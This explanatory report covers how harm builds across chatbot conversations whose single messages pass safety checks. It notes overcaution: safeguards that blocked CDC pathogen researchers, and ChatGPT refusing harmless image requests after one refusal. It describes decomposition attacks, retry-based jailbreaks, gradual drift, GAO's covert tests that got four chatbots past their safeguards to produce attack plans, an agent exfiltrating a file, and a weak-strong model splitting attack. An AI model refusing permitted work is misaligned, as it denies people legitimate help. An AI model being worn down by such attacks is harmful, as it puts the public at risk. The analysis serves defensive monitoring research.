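# Risk that accumulates across a conversation when every message looks acceptable

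## How acceptable messages can make an unacceptable conversation

Companies that run chatbots on large language models (programs that generate text in reply to text) usually add safety checks that examine the user's message, the model's reply, or both, and then allow or block the exchange. Most of these checks examine one exchange at a time, so they need little computing power and are easy to test. This approach works well for harmful requests contained in a single message, but less well when the harm comes from a combination of messages that would each pass inspection alone. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) named this failure "conversational risk accumulation" in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*.

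Other fields have versions of this problem. Privacy researchers have long known that facts that reveal little individually can expose a person when combined. Banks look for structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to avoid a legal reporting requirement. In each case, someone has to decide what to add up, over what period, by what rule, and what total should trigger action.

### Turns, gates and detectors

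A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and a session is a whole conversation. A per-turn gate is a check that allows or blocks a turn by looking at that turn alone. Typically, it gives the turn a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and a session's four turns score 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The gate allows all four, and would allow any number of similar turns, because it doesn't take earlier turns into account.

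A stateful monitor bases its verdict on the current turn and on what it has kept from earlier turns or sessions. It needs an aggregation rule, a formula or procedure that combines evidence from many turns into one verdict. The simplest rule is to add up the turns' scores. On the same four turns, the running total goes 0.3, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5, so a monitor with a session threshold of 1.2 acts at the fourth turn. Addition is crude, because a harmless conversation whose turns score 0.1 each also reaches 1.2 at its twelfth turn.

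At a given threshold, a detector's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, tested a conversation-level detector on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones. It flagged 534 of the attacks (a recall of 90.8%) and 121 of the harmless conversations (a false-positive rate of 1.2%).

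Both figures depend on the threshold. Suppose a detector scores three harmful sessions 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.55 catches two of the three harmful sessions and raises no false alarms. A threshold of 0.25 catches all three but raises two false alarms. AUROC measures performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Here the harmful session scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. An operator still has to choose a threshold, and a bad choice can cause missed sessions or false alarms even when the ranking is perfect.

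### The formal definition

Mishra and colleagues write a session as S = (t₁, …, tₙ), where each turn tᵢ pairs a user input with a model reply. A label y(S) equals 1 if the session as a whole violates some policy and 0 if it does not. A function g gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1, computed from that turn alone. Risk has accumulated across the session when three conditions hold:

1. y(S) = 1, so the session violates the policy.
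2. The highest value of g(tᵢ) over all turns is below τ, the turn threshold.
3. There exists a function G, which scores each turn in the light of the turns before it, whose highest value over the session is at least θ, the session threshold.

The four-turn session above meets the second condition because its highest turn score, 0.5, is below the τ of 0.7. It also meets the third because its running total, G, is 1.5, above the θ of 1.2. (G can exceed 1 because the definition sets no upper limit on it.) Whether the session counts as a case then depends on the first condition. No score can settle that, so someone has to judge whether the conversation as a whole broke a rule.

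The definition depends on the gate. If g is weak and scores nearly everything low, many more sessions meet the second condition, including some that contain a plainly bad turn. A count of such sessions therefore reflects both the quality of the gate and the conversations themselves.

### Does the third condition exclude undetectable harm?

Read literally, the third condition excludes nothing. It requires only that some G reaches θ on the session, and a function that gives every turn of every conversation the maximum score does that. Mishra and colleagues presumably intend a G that also keeps harmless sessions below θ, but the definition does not require this. If that requirement is added, the outcome depends on where the label y comes from.

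If y depends only on the words of the transcript, the label itself can serve as G, with G high at the turn where the transcript first violates the policy and low everywhere else. The third condition then follows from the first, because G only has to exist. Nobody needs to know how to compute it, let alone run it on live traffic.

Now suppose that y depends partly on facts outside the transcript. Two people ask the same eight questions about a former classmate's career, one to write a reunion booklet and the other to track down the classmate, who has cut off contact. Only the second session does harm, but the transcripts are identical, so any G gives them the same score. On this reading, the third condition does exclude by definition the cases that no monitor can detect. A company can avoid this problem by basing its policy on the text alone and refusing eight-fact profiles to everybody, but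 then it also refuses the person writing the reunion booklet.

Partial overlap lies between these extremes. Statisticians measure it with the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. Here, the two distributions are of harmful and harmless transcripts, and an event is any set of transcripts that a detector might flag. A detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most this distance, a general bound that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies to the detection of machine-written text. If the distance is 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of harmless transcripts catches at most 21% of harmful ones. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the corresponding upper limit on AUROC as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.68 in this example. If the distance is zero, the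 limit is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

The same mathematics shows why history helps. If harmful and harmless cases differ by a small distance δ in each of n independent samples, the distance between the two full sets of samples is at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2). For δ = 0.2, this bound guarantees nothing at 8 samples but reaches 0.73 at 100 and 0.96 at 200. These figures don't apply directly to conversations, because turns are not independent, but dependence can make harm easier to detect. Each question may be just as common among harmless users as among harmful ones, while the combination is rare among harmless users. A monitor that sees every turn may then have strong evidence of harm where a gate that sees only one turn has none.

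It would be cleaner to define the failure by the first two conditions alone and measure detectability separately, along with a false-positive rate. Otherwise a benchmark can favor cases that can be decided from the text alone. Mishra and colleagues built their benchmark by pairing harmful sessions with harmless ones of matching topic and length, and a language model that read the full transcripts separated the two groups perfectly. Such a test would exclude cases like the two people with the same eight questions.

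### Four mechanisms

Acceptable messages can add up to an unacceptable conversation in several ways, which differ in where the harm becomes visible. Mishra and colleagues sort their cases into five types, which they offer as a starting point and have not shown to be mutually exclusive. Grouping the ways by what a reader could see gives four mechanisms, which cut across some of those types and include one that Mishra and colleagues do not have.

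| Mechanism | Can a reader of the last reply alone see the harm? | Can a reader of the whole session? | Nearest types in Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts combined outside the conversation | No | Sometimes; the finished result may never appear | Fragmentation |
| Facts that identify someone only together | No | Usually, unless the user already held some of the facts | Aggregation leakage |
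| Gradual drift | Yes, if the reader knows the rule | Yes | Intent drift, behavioral conditioning, context poisoning |
| Repeated tries at one request | Yes, if the last try is the one that worked | Yes | None |

**Parts combined outside the conversation.** An escape-room company tells its assistant never to reveal the code of a padlock. A player asks how many strings a cello has, how many planets orbit the Sun and how many legs an ant has, then writes down 4, 8 and 6 and opens the lock. The whole session contains only three trivia questions, and a reader would have to know the puzzle to object to them. Researchers call it a decomposition attack when somebody gets help with a harmful task this way, by asking for parts that each look harmless and combining the answers elsewhere. The parts are generally dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends, and experiments have shown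 that the method works on real models.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed an alternative definition of harm based on this case. They distinguish two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants to make the model give one forbidden reply, so the score is 1 if the reply belongs to a forbidden set and 0 if not. An inferential adversary wants to learn something forbidden and can infer it from permissible replies, so the score is the information gained. For a question with one correct answer, let p₀ be the probability the adversary assigns to that answer before the conversation and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leakage is then p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀). A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm alone would score them equally, although the second adversary still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by p₁ gives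 scores of about 1.98 and 0.02 (using natural logarithms).

This definition fits the padlock example, where every reply is permissible and the player still ends up with the code. It also makes harm depend on p₀, which the transcript does not contain. The same answers reveal a lot to a novice but nothing to an expert who already knew them. An operator who adopts this definition has to estimate what the user knew beforehand and accept that the text alone does not determine y.

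**Facts that identify someone only together.** A user asks about an unnamed resident of a town with 40,000 adults. One reply mentions that the person is left-handed, which leaves perhaps 4,000 candidates. Another mentions a teaching job, and if one adult in fifty teaches, 80 remain. A third mentions beekeeping, and if one in eighty keeps bees, one candidate is left (assuming the traits are unrelated). Someone who reads only the last reply learns just that somebody keeps bees, while someone who reads the whole session has all three facts and can do the same arithmetic as the user. In this respect, the mechanism is easier for a monitor to detect than the one in the padlock example.

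The advantage disappears if the user arrived with two of the facts and needed only the third. Database researchers found this limit long ago. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) reviews their results and reports that no system that gives useful answers can guarantee that access to it reveals nothing new about a person if the adversary may hold arbitrary outside information. People can even lose privacy through a database that does not include them, because facts about others are correlated with facts about them. The review also describes a theorem of Dinur and Nissim about small, innocent-looking queries. Someone with no prior knowledge can reconstruct almost all of a database of n rows from a number of random counting queries only modestly larger than n, unless the answers contain errors on the order of √n, or roughly 100 for a database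 of 10,000 rows. Deciding whether a given set of queries is safe against such inference is, in general, computationally intractable. A chatbot also answers many small questions for people whose prior knowledge it cannot inspect, although it is not a database of counts.

**Gradual drift.** Mishra and colleagues give a classroom example. A student asks a tutoring assistant for a hint, then for more specific guidance, and eventually has a full solution, although every request looked like a reasonable next step. The reply that gives the solution is unacceptable on its own, because a reader who knows that the assistant may give hints but not solutions could object to it without seeing the earlier messages. Two of their other types also belong here. In one, repeated pressure weakens the model's refusals. In the other, a user plants misleading instructions early in the chat that distort later replies.

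Drift fits the formal definition awkwardly. If the final reply breaks the rule, a good per-turn gate should score it above τ, and the session then fails the second condition. The session counts as accumulated risk only when the gate misses a reply it could have caught. The remedy could be a better gate or a monitor with memory, and the monitor may act before the bad reply is written. The case for memory is stronger when the gate reads only user messages, because "now do the last step too" can't be understood without the earlier turns.

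**Repeated tries at one request.** A user asks an assistant for a password it has been told to keep secret, is refused, and keeps rewording the request until the assistant reveals it. The harm is fully visible in that final reply. The earlier turns were failed attempts that added no information and need not have changed the model's behaviour, but they show persistence, which is evidence about the user. Login systems have used such evidence for decades. *Passlab* (2020), a tool for setting password rules, treats the lockout limit as a calculation of how many wrong entries a system can permit while keeping the chance of a successful guess below a chosen figure. It also notes that a stranger can lock out an account's owner by typing wrong passwords on purpose. A chatbot that counts refusals has a milder form of this problem when honest users reword a clumsy question.

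### Retrying as a rival explanation

Repetition could account for much of what looks like accumulation. If a long conversation succeeds more often than a single message, it may be because the user built something up over many turns, or because the user had more chances to succeed.

If each try has a probability p of success, independent of the other tries, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for repeated attempts to solve mathematics problems and to jailbreak a model, which means making it produce what its rules forbid. With a 2% chance per try, the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds is about 64%. Keeping that chance below 10% would require stopping the user after five tries.

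A per-turn gate with no memory of earlier turns lowers the chance that each try succeeds (p), but doesn't limit the number of tries (k). Suppose the gate checks the model's replies and catches 90% of failures, independently each time. The chance per try falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that at least one of 50 tries succeeds falls to about 10%. With 500 tries, that chance is back to 63%.

The formula needs two corrections to fit real data. The first is that requests differ in difficulty. If half of all requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the average chance per try is still 2%, but the average success rate after 50 tries is about 44% instead of 64%. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in results for 159 harmful prompts tried against several leading models. Success on each individual prompt followed the formula, but the average over prompts rose much more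 slowly because a minority of prompts had tiny chances of success. The exception was a small model for which every prompt succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so its average rose faster. A slowly rising average is therefore not evidence that retrying is ineffective.

The other correction concerns whether attempts are independent. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how researchers measure model safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that near-duplicates of one prompt, independently drawn variants and attempts that adapt to earlier replies produce different curves. They treat success in one attempt, in many attempts and in a multi-turn conversation as three different quantities, and warn against converting one into another. Independence is doubtful within a single session because the model can read its earlier refusals, which may make the next refusal more or less likely.

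Still, repetition has an effect even without a conversation. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) drew several replies to one unchanged prompt and found failures that did not appear in a single reply. Much of the increase in failures found came from going from a small to a moderate number of samples, and further samples added less. Each sample started from the same prompt, so nothing accumulated between them.

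The strongest claim for retrying comes from a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues. According to Corll's summary, the study found that multi-turn jailbreaks are approximately equivalent to resampling single-turn ones, and that success after k tries follows the curve S(k) = A − B·e^(−ck). This generalizes the retry formula. Setting A and B to 1 and c to −ln(1 − p) gives exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and an A below 1 allows for requests that never succeed. Corll concludes that a detector should look mainly for persistence. The fit is suggestive, but it doesn't distinguish retrying from other explanations, because a conversation that wore down a model's refusals on some requests and never on others could also produce a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off.

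The number of attempts explains a good part of the success of some multi-turn methods and little of the success of others. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, capped the retries and total interactions of five such methods, three succeeded much less often and two barely changed. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single prompts and whole conversations with the same aims one attempt each. The conversations succeeded more often, and longer ones did better still. The comparison is not perfectly even, because a six-turn conversation gives the model six chances to slip. But turns that only prepare for the forbidden request are not attempts at it, and when they make the final request more likely to succeed, the conversation history has changed what the model does. Resampling a single prompt would not reproduce this drift.

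Retrying also cannot explain part of the problem, even in principle. The formula assumes that success means getting one forbidden reply. In the padlock and beekeeper examples no reply is forbidden, so p is zero, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is zero however large k is. Yet the player still gets the code. Glukhov and colleagues observe that the usual success rate in jailbreak research counts explicitly forbidden outputs, so it detects repetition and drift but misses both kinds of combination. The finding that multi-turn success resembles retrying therefore applies only to attacks that this measure can detect.

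## Why judging each message alone fails

A per-turn gate can fail on a conversation even when it judges every turn correctly. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The gate has access only to the current turn.
2. A harmful whole can consist of parts that each score below the gate's threshold.
3. Those parts are dual-use, and honest users often ask for them.
4. The user keeps the earlier answers and can combine them, while the gate keeps nothing.

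If all four are true, the operator must choose between a gate that allows the parts, so a patient user can collect them all, and one that blocks them and turns away many honest people.

In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give an example with no attacker. A company lets an AI agent buy office supplies. No purchase may exceed $100 without approval, and the day's total may not exceed $250. The agent makes three purchases of $90, or $270 in all. A check that looks at one purchase at a time gets the same input each time, so it returns the same verdict. It either approves all three, which breaks the daily limit, or blocks all three, including the first two, which broke no rule. Kurady and colleagues argue that a more accurate check would not help, because its input does not include the running total.

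Dollars add up neatly and harm in a conversation does not. Each premise therefore needs testing against the remedies that a sceptic would propose.

### Lowering the threshold

In the purchasing example, a stricter cap on each purchase works if the company also limits the number of purchases. An agent that can buy at most five times a day stays within $250 if each purchase is capped at $50. If the number of purchases is unlimited, no cap above zero guarantees the daily limit. The stricter cap also means that the company has to approve every $90 purchase, even on days when the agent buys nothing else.

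In a conversation, a lower threshold helps if the harmful parts look slightly unusual. Suppose each part scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 stops the conversation at the first such part. But if 5% of honest turns also score 0.4 or more, an honest session of 20 turns has a 64% chance of at least one wrong refusal, assuming the turns are independent. If only 0.1% of honest turns score that high, the chance is 2%, which many operators would accept. Lowering the threshold works for parts that honest users rarely request, but it doesn't help with the question about cello strings in the padlock example, which scores the same as any other trivia question.

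### Checking replies instead of requests

Another remedy is to check the model's replies, since a gate that checks only the user's messages may miss what the model reveals. This addresses a large part of the problem, including the cases of the tutoring assistant's full solution and the secret password, because both appear in a reply.

Judging each message alone fails when no single reply contains the harm. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that sends any account with more than $250,000 of losses in five years to a manager. The first document shows losses of $210,000, and the check correctly lets the account through. A later document adds $75,000, and nothing checks the new total of $285,000. Kurady and colleagues agree that running the check last works for a single quantity. But that check needs the total from the earlier steps, so it no longer looks at one step alone. A chatbot poses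 a further difficulty because the last step may happen outside the conversation, as in the padlock example.

A similar problem arises with software agents, which carry out actions as well as write text. *NEXUS* (2026) presents a safety monitor for such agents and tests it on 120 multi-turn sessions. In one session, an agent reads a sensitive file, summarizes it and then sends the contents to an outside address. Without memory of earlier steps, the monitor allows the last action because it is a plain network request that breaks no rule, but the version with memory flags it because it has recorded where the contents came from. Over the whole benchmark, the version with memory caught every critical turn and the version without it caught none. This contrast is partly a product of the study's design, since no single step in these sessions contains the full unsafe pattern and at least two of the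 monitor's rules target the same patterns that the benchmark tests. The result confirms that judging each step alone can miss unsafe sequences, but it gives little idea of how often such sequences occur in real traffic.

### Refusing every dual-use part

An operator could refuse anything that might contribute to harm, but this would also block honest users. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that during a hantavirus outbreak, the restrictions on Anthropic's model Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens. Similarly, refusing to look for software flaws would also hinder the people who repair them. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes defenders who use generative AI to find vulnerabilities in source code and attackers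 who use AI to search for new techniques.

A list of forbidden parts also has no natural end, because almost any fact can contribute to some harmful whole. To protect the padlock, for example, the list would have to include the number of legs on an ant.

Still, the remedy works in two situations. The first is when the harmful task has a bottleneck, a part that it requires but few honest users need. Refusing that part stops the whole task, even if every other part stays available. The second is when the service has a narrow purpose. A furniture shop's assistant can refuse every question about pathogens without losing customers, but a general-purpose assistant cannot.

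### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO tested how well the safeguards on widely used chatbots hold up against a persistent user (*Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 16, 2026, and released November 18). It picked the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok). With help from experts, it chose two scenarios, an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labeled them A to D, so readers cannot tell which product gave which result. The companies did not know they were being tested.

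Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, writes that each test ended when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours. Each suggested a method and a location, and three also suggested a time. GAO checked the material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged it sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The investigators built nothing and, according to Brinsa, could not verify every step.

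In all four tests, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got past them each time with what GAO calls common techniques, though GAO did not publish the prompts. Brinsa adds that the investigators' prewritten opening prompts failed on every platform. They got the useful information only after continuing the conversations.

The companies' own counts look much better than these outcomes. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy, a pass rate of over 99%. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh describes a similar discussion with an unnamed company about more than 300 prompts. The company classed a third of the results as benign, a third as refusals and a third as redirections toward something less harmful. By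 that count, few or none of the answers were harmful, yet Walsh says the testers got the information they wanted.

Two explanations fit these numbers. The harm may have come from a few unacceptable replies, in which case a better gate on replies could have prevented the outcome. By the retry formula, a failure rate of 1% gives a 96% chance of at least one failure in 325 replies. Alternatively, much of the plan may have come from acceptable replies, which even a gate that applied the policy perfectly would have let through. Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether both are partly right.

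The tests do not isolate the effect of per-turn gates, because GAO did not compare safeguards with and without memory, and the chatbots may have used earlier turns when deciding what to refuse. The results also describe the products as they were in the spring, and all four companies told GAO that they have improved them since. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, will nonetheless hold hearings on AI risks in January in response to the findings, as Mascaro reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026).

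### Are the parts public anyway?

According to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information that the testers obtained was not new, but the platforms put it together into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This finding counts against another objection, which accepts that judging each message alone fails but holds that the failure doesn't matter because refusing to repeat information already in a library or on the web protects nobody.

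Combining public facts can produce information that was not public before. In the beekeeping example, a photograph may show that someone is left-handed, a school website may list the teaching job and a club newsletter may mention the bees. Each fact is public, yet no page identifies the person as the one who fits all three. Somebody has to work out which facts to look for, find them and put them together. GAO made the same point in testimony about publicly accessible information on the US military, saying that traces of digital activity can build up over time into a profile that reveals sensitive or classified information, and that the aggregated data can undermine national security.

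The objection succeeds if the finished whole is public and easy to find. The leakage measure of Glukhov and colleagues, p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀), shows why, provided that p₀ is the user's chance of reaching the answer with the same time and effort but without the model. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of finding the answer in ten minutes, whether with a search engine or with the model. Then p₀ and p₁ are both 0.9, the logarithm is zero and the model has leaked nothing. If the search would take months and most people would give up, p₀ stays low, and the same public facts count as a serious leak.

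Measuring how much time a model saves, or how much skill it replaces, therefore requires comparing people who do the same task with and without it. GAO timed the four platforms but did not time a team using only a search engine, so "weeks or months" is a judgment rather than a measurement. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Experiments on split tasks have measured the difference a model makes more directly.

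### When a professional and an attacker write the same thing

Even a monitor that read every word could not tell apart the two people who ask the same eight questions about a former classmate. The operator's choice is harder when one of the two needs the answer for work. Suppose a hospital has published a case report that doesn't name the patient. The hospital's privacy officer wants to know whether readers could still identify the patient, so she asks an assistant to narrow down the candidates using the age, town and occupation in the report. A stalker who wants to find the patient asks the same questions and gets the same answers.

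When a stalker and a privacy officer produce the same transcript, no monitor can tell them apart from the text alone, however long its memory or capable its model. Refusing at random doesn't help either. If the monitor refuses this transcript 30% of the time, it stops 30% of both the stalkers and the privacy officers.

Walsh told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". When two conversations are identical, "currently" is too optimistic, because no future model could find a difference that the text does not contain. Long conversations rarely match word for word, but an attacker who writes as a professional would is almost as hard to tell apart from a real one.

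To tell the two people apart, an operator needs information from outside the text. Context is the option that companies mention most. In a letter to GAO quoted by Brinsa, OpenAI says models should refuse when the available context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate elsewhere. But a purpose that the user types into the chat is part of the text, so the stalker can claim to be the privacy officer too. Anthropic concedes in its letter that a determined tester can sometimes obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Context separates the two people only if the user cannot write it. For example, if the hospital offers the assistant only on its internal network, the operator knows that the person asking probably works there.

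An account can also carry information about its holder, but how much depends on how hard the account is to get. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, told GAO that the output in the test came from paid US accounts, which have their own moderation policies. According to Brinsa, the company treats such accounts as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's investigators had simply bought theirs. Strong credentials are harder to get, but people steal them. GAO describes an attack in February 2026 in which someone with little skill reused credentials stolen in earlier incidents.

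Verification means checking the user's claim with somebody else, such as the hospital. It would probably have worked for the CDC researchers, whose employer is a public agency that can confirm who they are. But it is slow, requires users to give up some privacy, and excludes students, journalists and hobbyists who have no institution to vouch for them. It also doesn't guarantee good intentions, since a real privacy officer could be a stalker.

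When none of this is available or worth doing, the operator has to accept either helping some attackers or refusing some honest users. Helping everyone who sends this transcript makes sense if the benefit to the honest users outweighs the harm done by the rest. If the harm is grave enough, even a small number of attackers can outweigh that benefit. The operator can sometimes reduce the harm from these errors. For example, the assistant could say, without naming anyone, that the case report points to a single person and that removing the occupation would fix this. That gives the privacy officer what she needs and the stalker much less, although the assistant still does not know which of them is asking. This works only when the two need different things from the answer.

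### Refusals as lost evidence

A gate without memory also discards its own past refusals, which are evidence about whether a session is harmful. Suppose a refusal is ten times as likely on a turn in a harmful session as on a turn in an honest one, and each refusal is independent of the others. Three refusals in a row are then a thousand times as likely in the harmful session. That figure is too high for real conversations, because an honest user can be refused three times over the same awkward question, but the number of refusals is still some evidence.

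In another test session in *NEXUS*, an agent tries three times to delete a file, and the monitor blocks each attempt. The agent then asks to read something, which would pass the ordinary checks. A monitor without memory would allow the read, but one that has counted the three unsafe attempts asks for confirmation first. Asking for confirmation rather than blocking the read is proportionate, since the read may be harmless.

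The GAO tests suggest that deployed systems make too little use of such counts. If one platform refused a third of more than 300 prompts, the testers received about a hundred refusals, far more than an ordinary user is likely to see. The company offered the figure as a sign that its safeguards worked, but the refusals can equally be read as repeated warnings about the same customer. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended.

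Some products, however, do become more restrictive after refusing a request. For *The Violation State* (2026), DeVilling opened 30 ChatGPT sessions in November 2025 by asking it to remove a watermark from a copyrighted photograph, which it refused to do. He then asked in each session for four unrelated images, such as a coffee cup on a wooden table. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten control sessions without the opening request, it produced all 40 images. The cause could be a deliberate flag on the session or a filter that read the earlier exchange and misjudged the new requests, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

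After one refused request, nearly all of the user's later image requests failed, however harmless, and the effect did not fade over the roughly ten minutes that DeVilling observed. Requests for text still succeeded. The failed image requests are a counterexample to the claim that a refusal never affects later turns, but they also show how badly a crude memory can work. The effect ended with the session, and after each of the 30 violations the next conversation began with no warning and no sign of added scrutiny.

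## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests

Counting refusals is effective against a user who keeps asking for something forbidden, but less effective against a decomposition attack, because a user who asks only for harmless-looking parts may never be refused.

A decomposition attack can succeed without any reply that the model's rules forbid. A jailbreak needs such a reply, so a gate that recognized every forbidden reply would stop all jailbreaks but could still miss decomposition attacks. In a 2025 threat report, Nimmo and colleagues describe people who submitted fraudulent job applications and used language models at each step of the hiring process. Cover letters and practice answers to interview questions break no rule, and honest applicants ask for them too. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that classifying single requests more accurately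 does not help when honest users make the same requests as the attacker.

Real attacks often mix the two. An attacker may collect nine acceptable answers and a tenth that the model should have refused. A better gate could still have stopped that attack.

### What the guarded model adds

An attacker gains little from a well-guarded model if a search engine or an unguarded model could do the same job. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) sets out to measure the gain for an attacker who uses two models. The strong model is capable of the task but refuses harmful requests. The weak model runs on the attacker's own computer and answers anything, but lacks the knowledge to do the task. The attacker asks the strong model for parts of the task and has the weak model combine the answers, so the company that runs the strong model never sees the finished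 result.

Misuse uplift is the difference that the strong model makes. For a set of harmful tasks T,

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. If the weak model already completes 80% of the tasks, the uplift can't exceed 20 percentage points, however good the strong model is.

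Existing tests were badly suited to this. Most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, two versions of Anthropic's Claude answered over 99.9% of the questions without refusing, so an attacker would have had almost no refusals to get around.

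Brown and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 more harmful candidates, and put these through three filters:

1. Three capable models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 questions. Agreement between models served as a substitute for checking that the answer was correct.
2. Safety-trained versions of Claude had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
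3. Weak models had to get the question wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity.

The surviving questions seem to measure skill in biology. Ten models that seldom refuse ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on established biology benchmarks (a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's own biology questions).

The table gives the share of the 50 biology questions answered correctly with each attack. For jailbreaks, it gives the best result from the four methods tried on each model. The last column comes from an improved version of the splitting method.

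| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Through parts | Through parts, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |

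GPT-5 scored 1.3% when asked the questions directly and between 45% and 51% when they were split into parts. The uplift is smaller than that increase because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, which puts GPT-5's direct score far below what guessing would achieve, while the weak model scored close to guessing. If each question has four options, as in WMDP, guessing gives 25%, so the uplift is roughly 20 to 26 points.

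On four of the seven models, the best jailbreak did at least as well as either version of splitting. Splitting had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks far better than the others. A plausible explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to recognize jailbreaks and harmful questions, and that this training carried over only partly to the requests a task was split into.

It did carry over to some extent. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42.0%. These models evidently did not treat many of the parts as harmless, so this was not a pure decomposition attack. The unanswered parts also suggest that a system that records refusals would often have had some to count after all.

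The improvement on the refused questions came from access to the strong model's knowledge, not from working through hard questions in steps. When Brown and colleagues split ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model answers directly, accuracy fell.

Fifty multiple-choice questions are still limited evidence. When used to estimate performance on similar questions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference between 45.3% and 50.6% means little. Choosing the right option is also easier than carrying out a task. The results are dated too, since every model in the table has a successor.

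### Detecting the parts and detecting the user

Brown and colleagues also tested how well a per-turn gate could distinguish parts of the refused questions (the harmful class) from parts of ordinary WMDP questions (the harmless class). The refused questions began as rewrites of WMDP questions, so the two classes cover similar topics, and a detector can't succeed just by identifying prompts about biology.

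The gate was Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta. Its AUROC was 0.60 for parts of split tasks, not much better than guessing, and 0.71 for jailbreaks. After further training on a fifth of the prompts, it reached 0.76 for parts and 0.89 for jailbreaks. This training favored the defender because the same model wrote the training and test attacks, and a company would rarely have labeled examples of the exact attack it would face.

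The next step was to judge users instead of prompts. The simplest way is to read each user's most recent prompts, but ordinary requests then push older, suspicious ones out of view. Brown and colleagues proposed a buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores every prompt that a user sends.
2. The system keeps the 30 prompts with the highest scores from the user's whole history, or all of them if there are fewer than 30.
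3. When a new prompt arrives, a classifier reads the stored prompts in order, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's further requests.

The tests used simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, as the classifier in the third step, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at judging them together, which suggests that memory is most useful to a classifier that can work out how the stored prompts relate.

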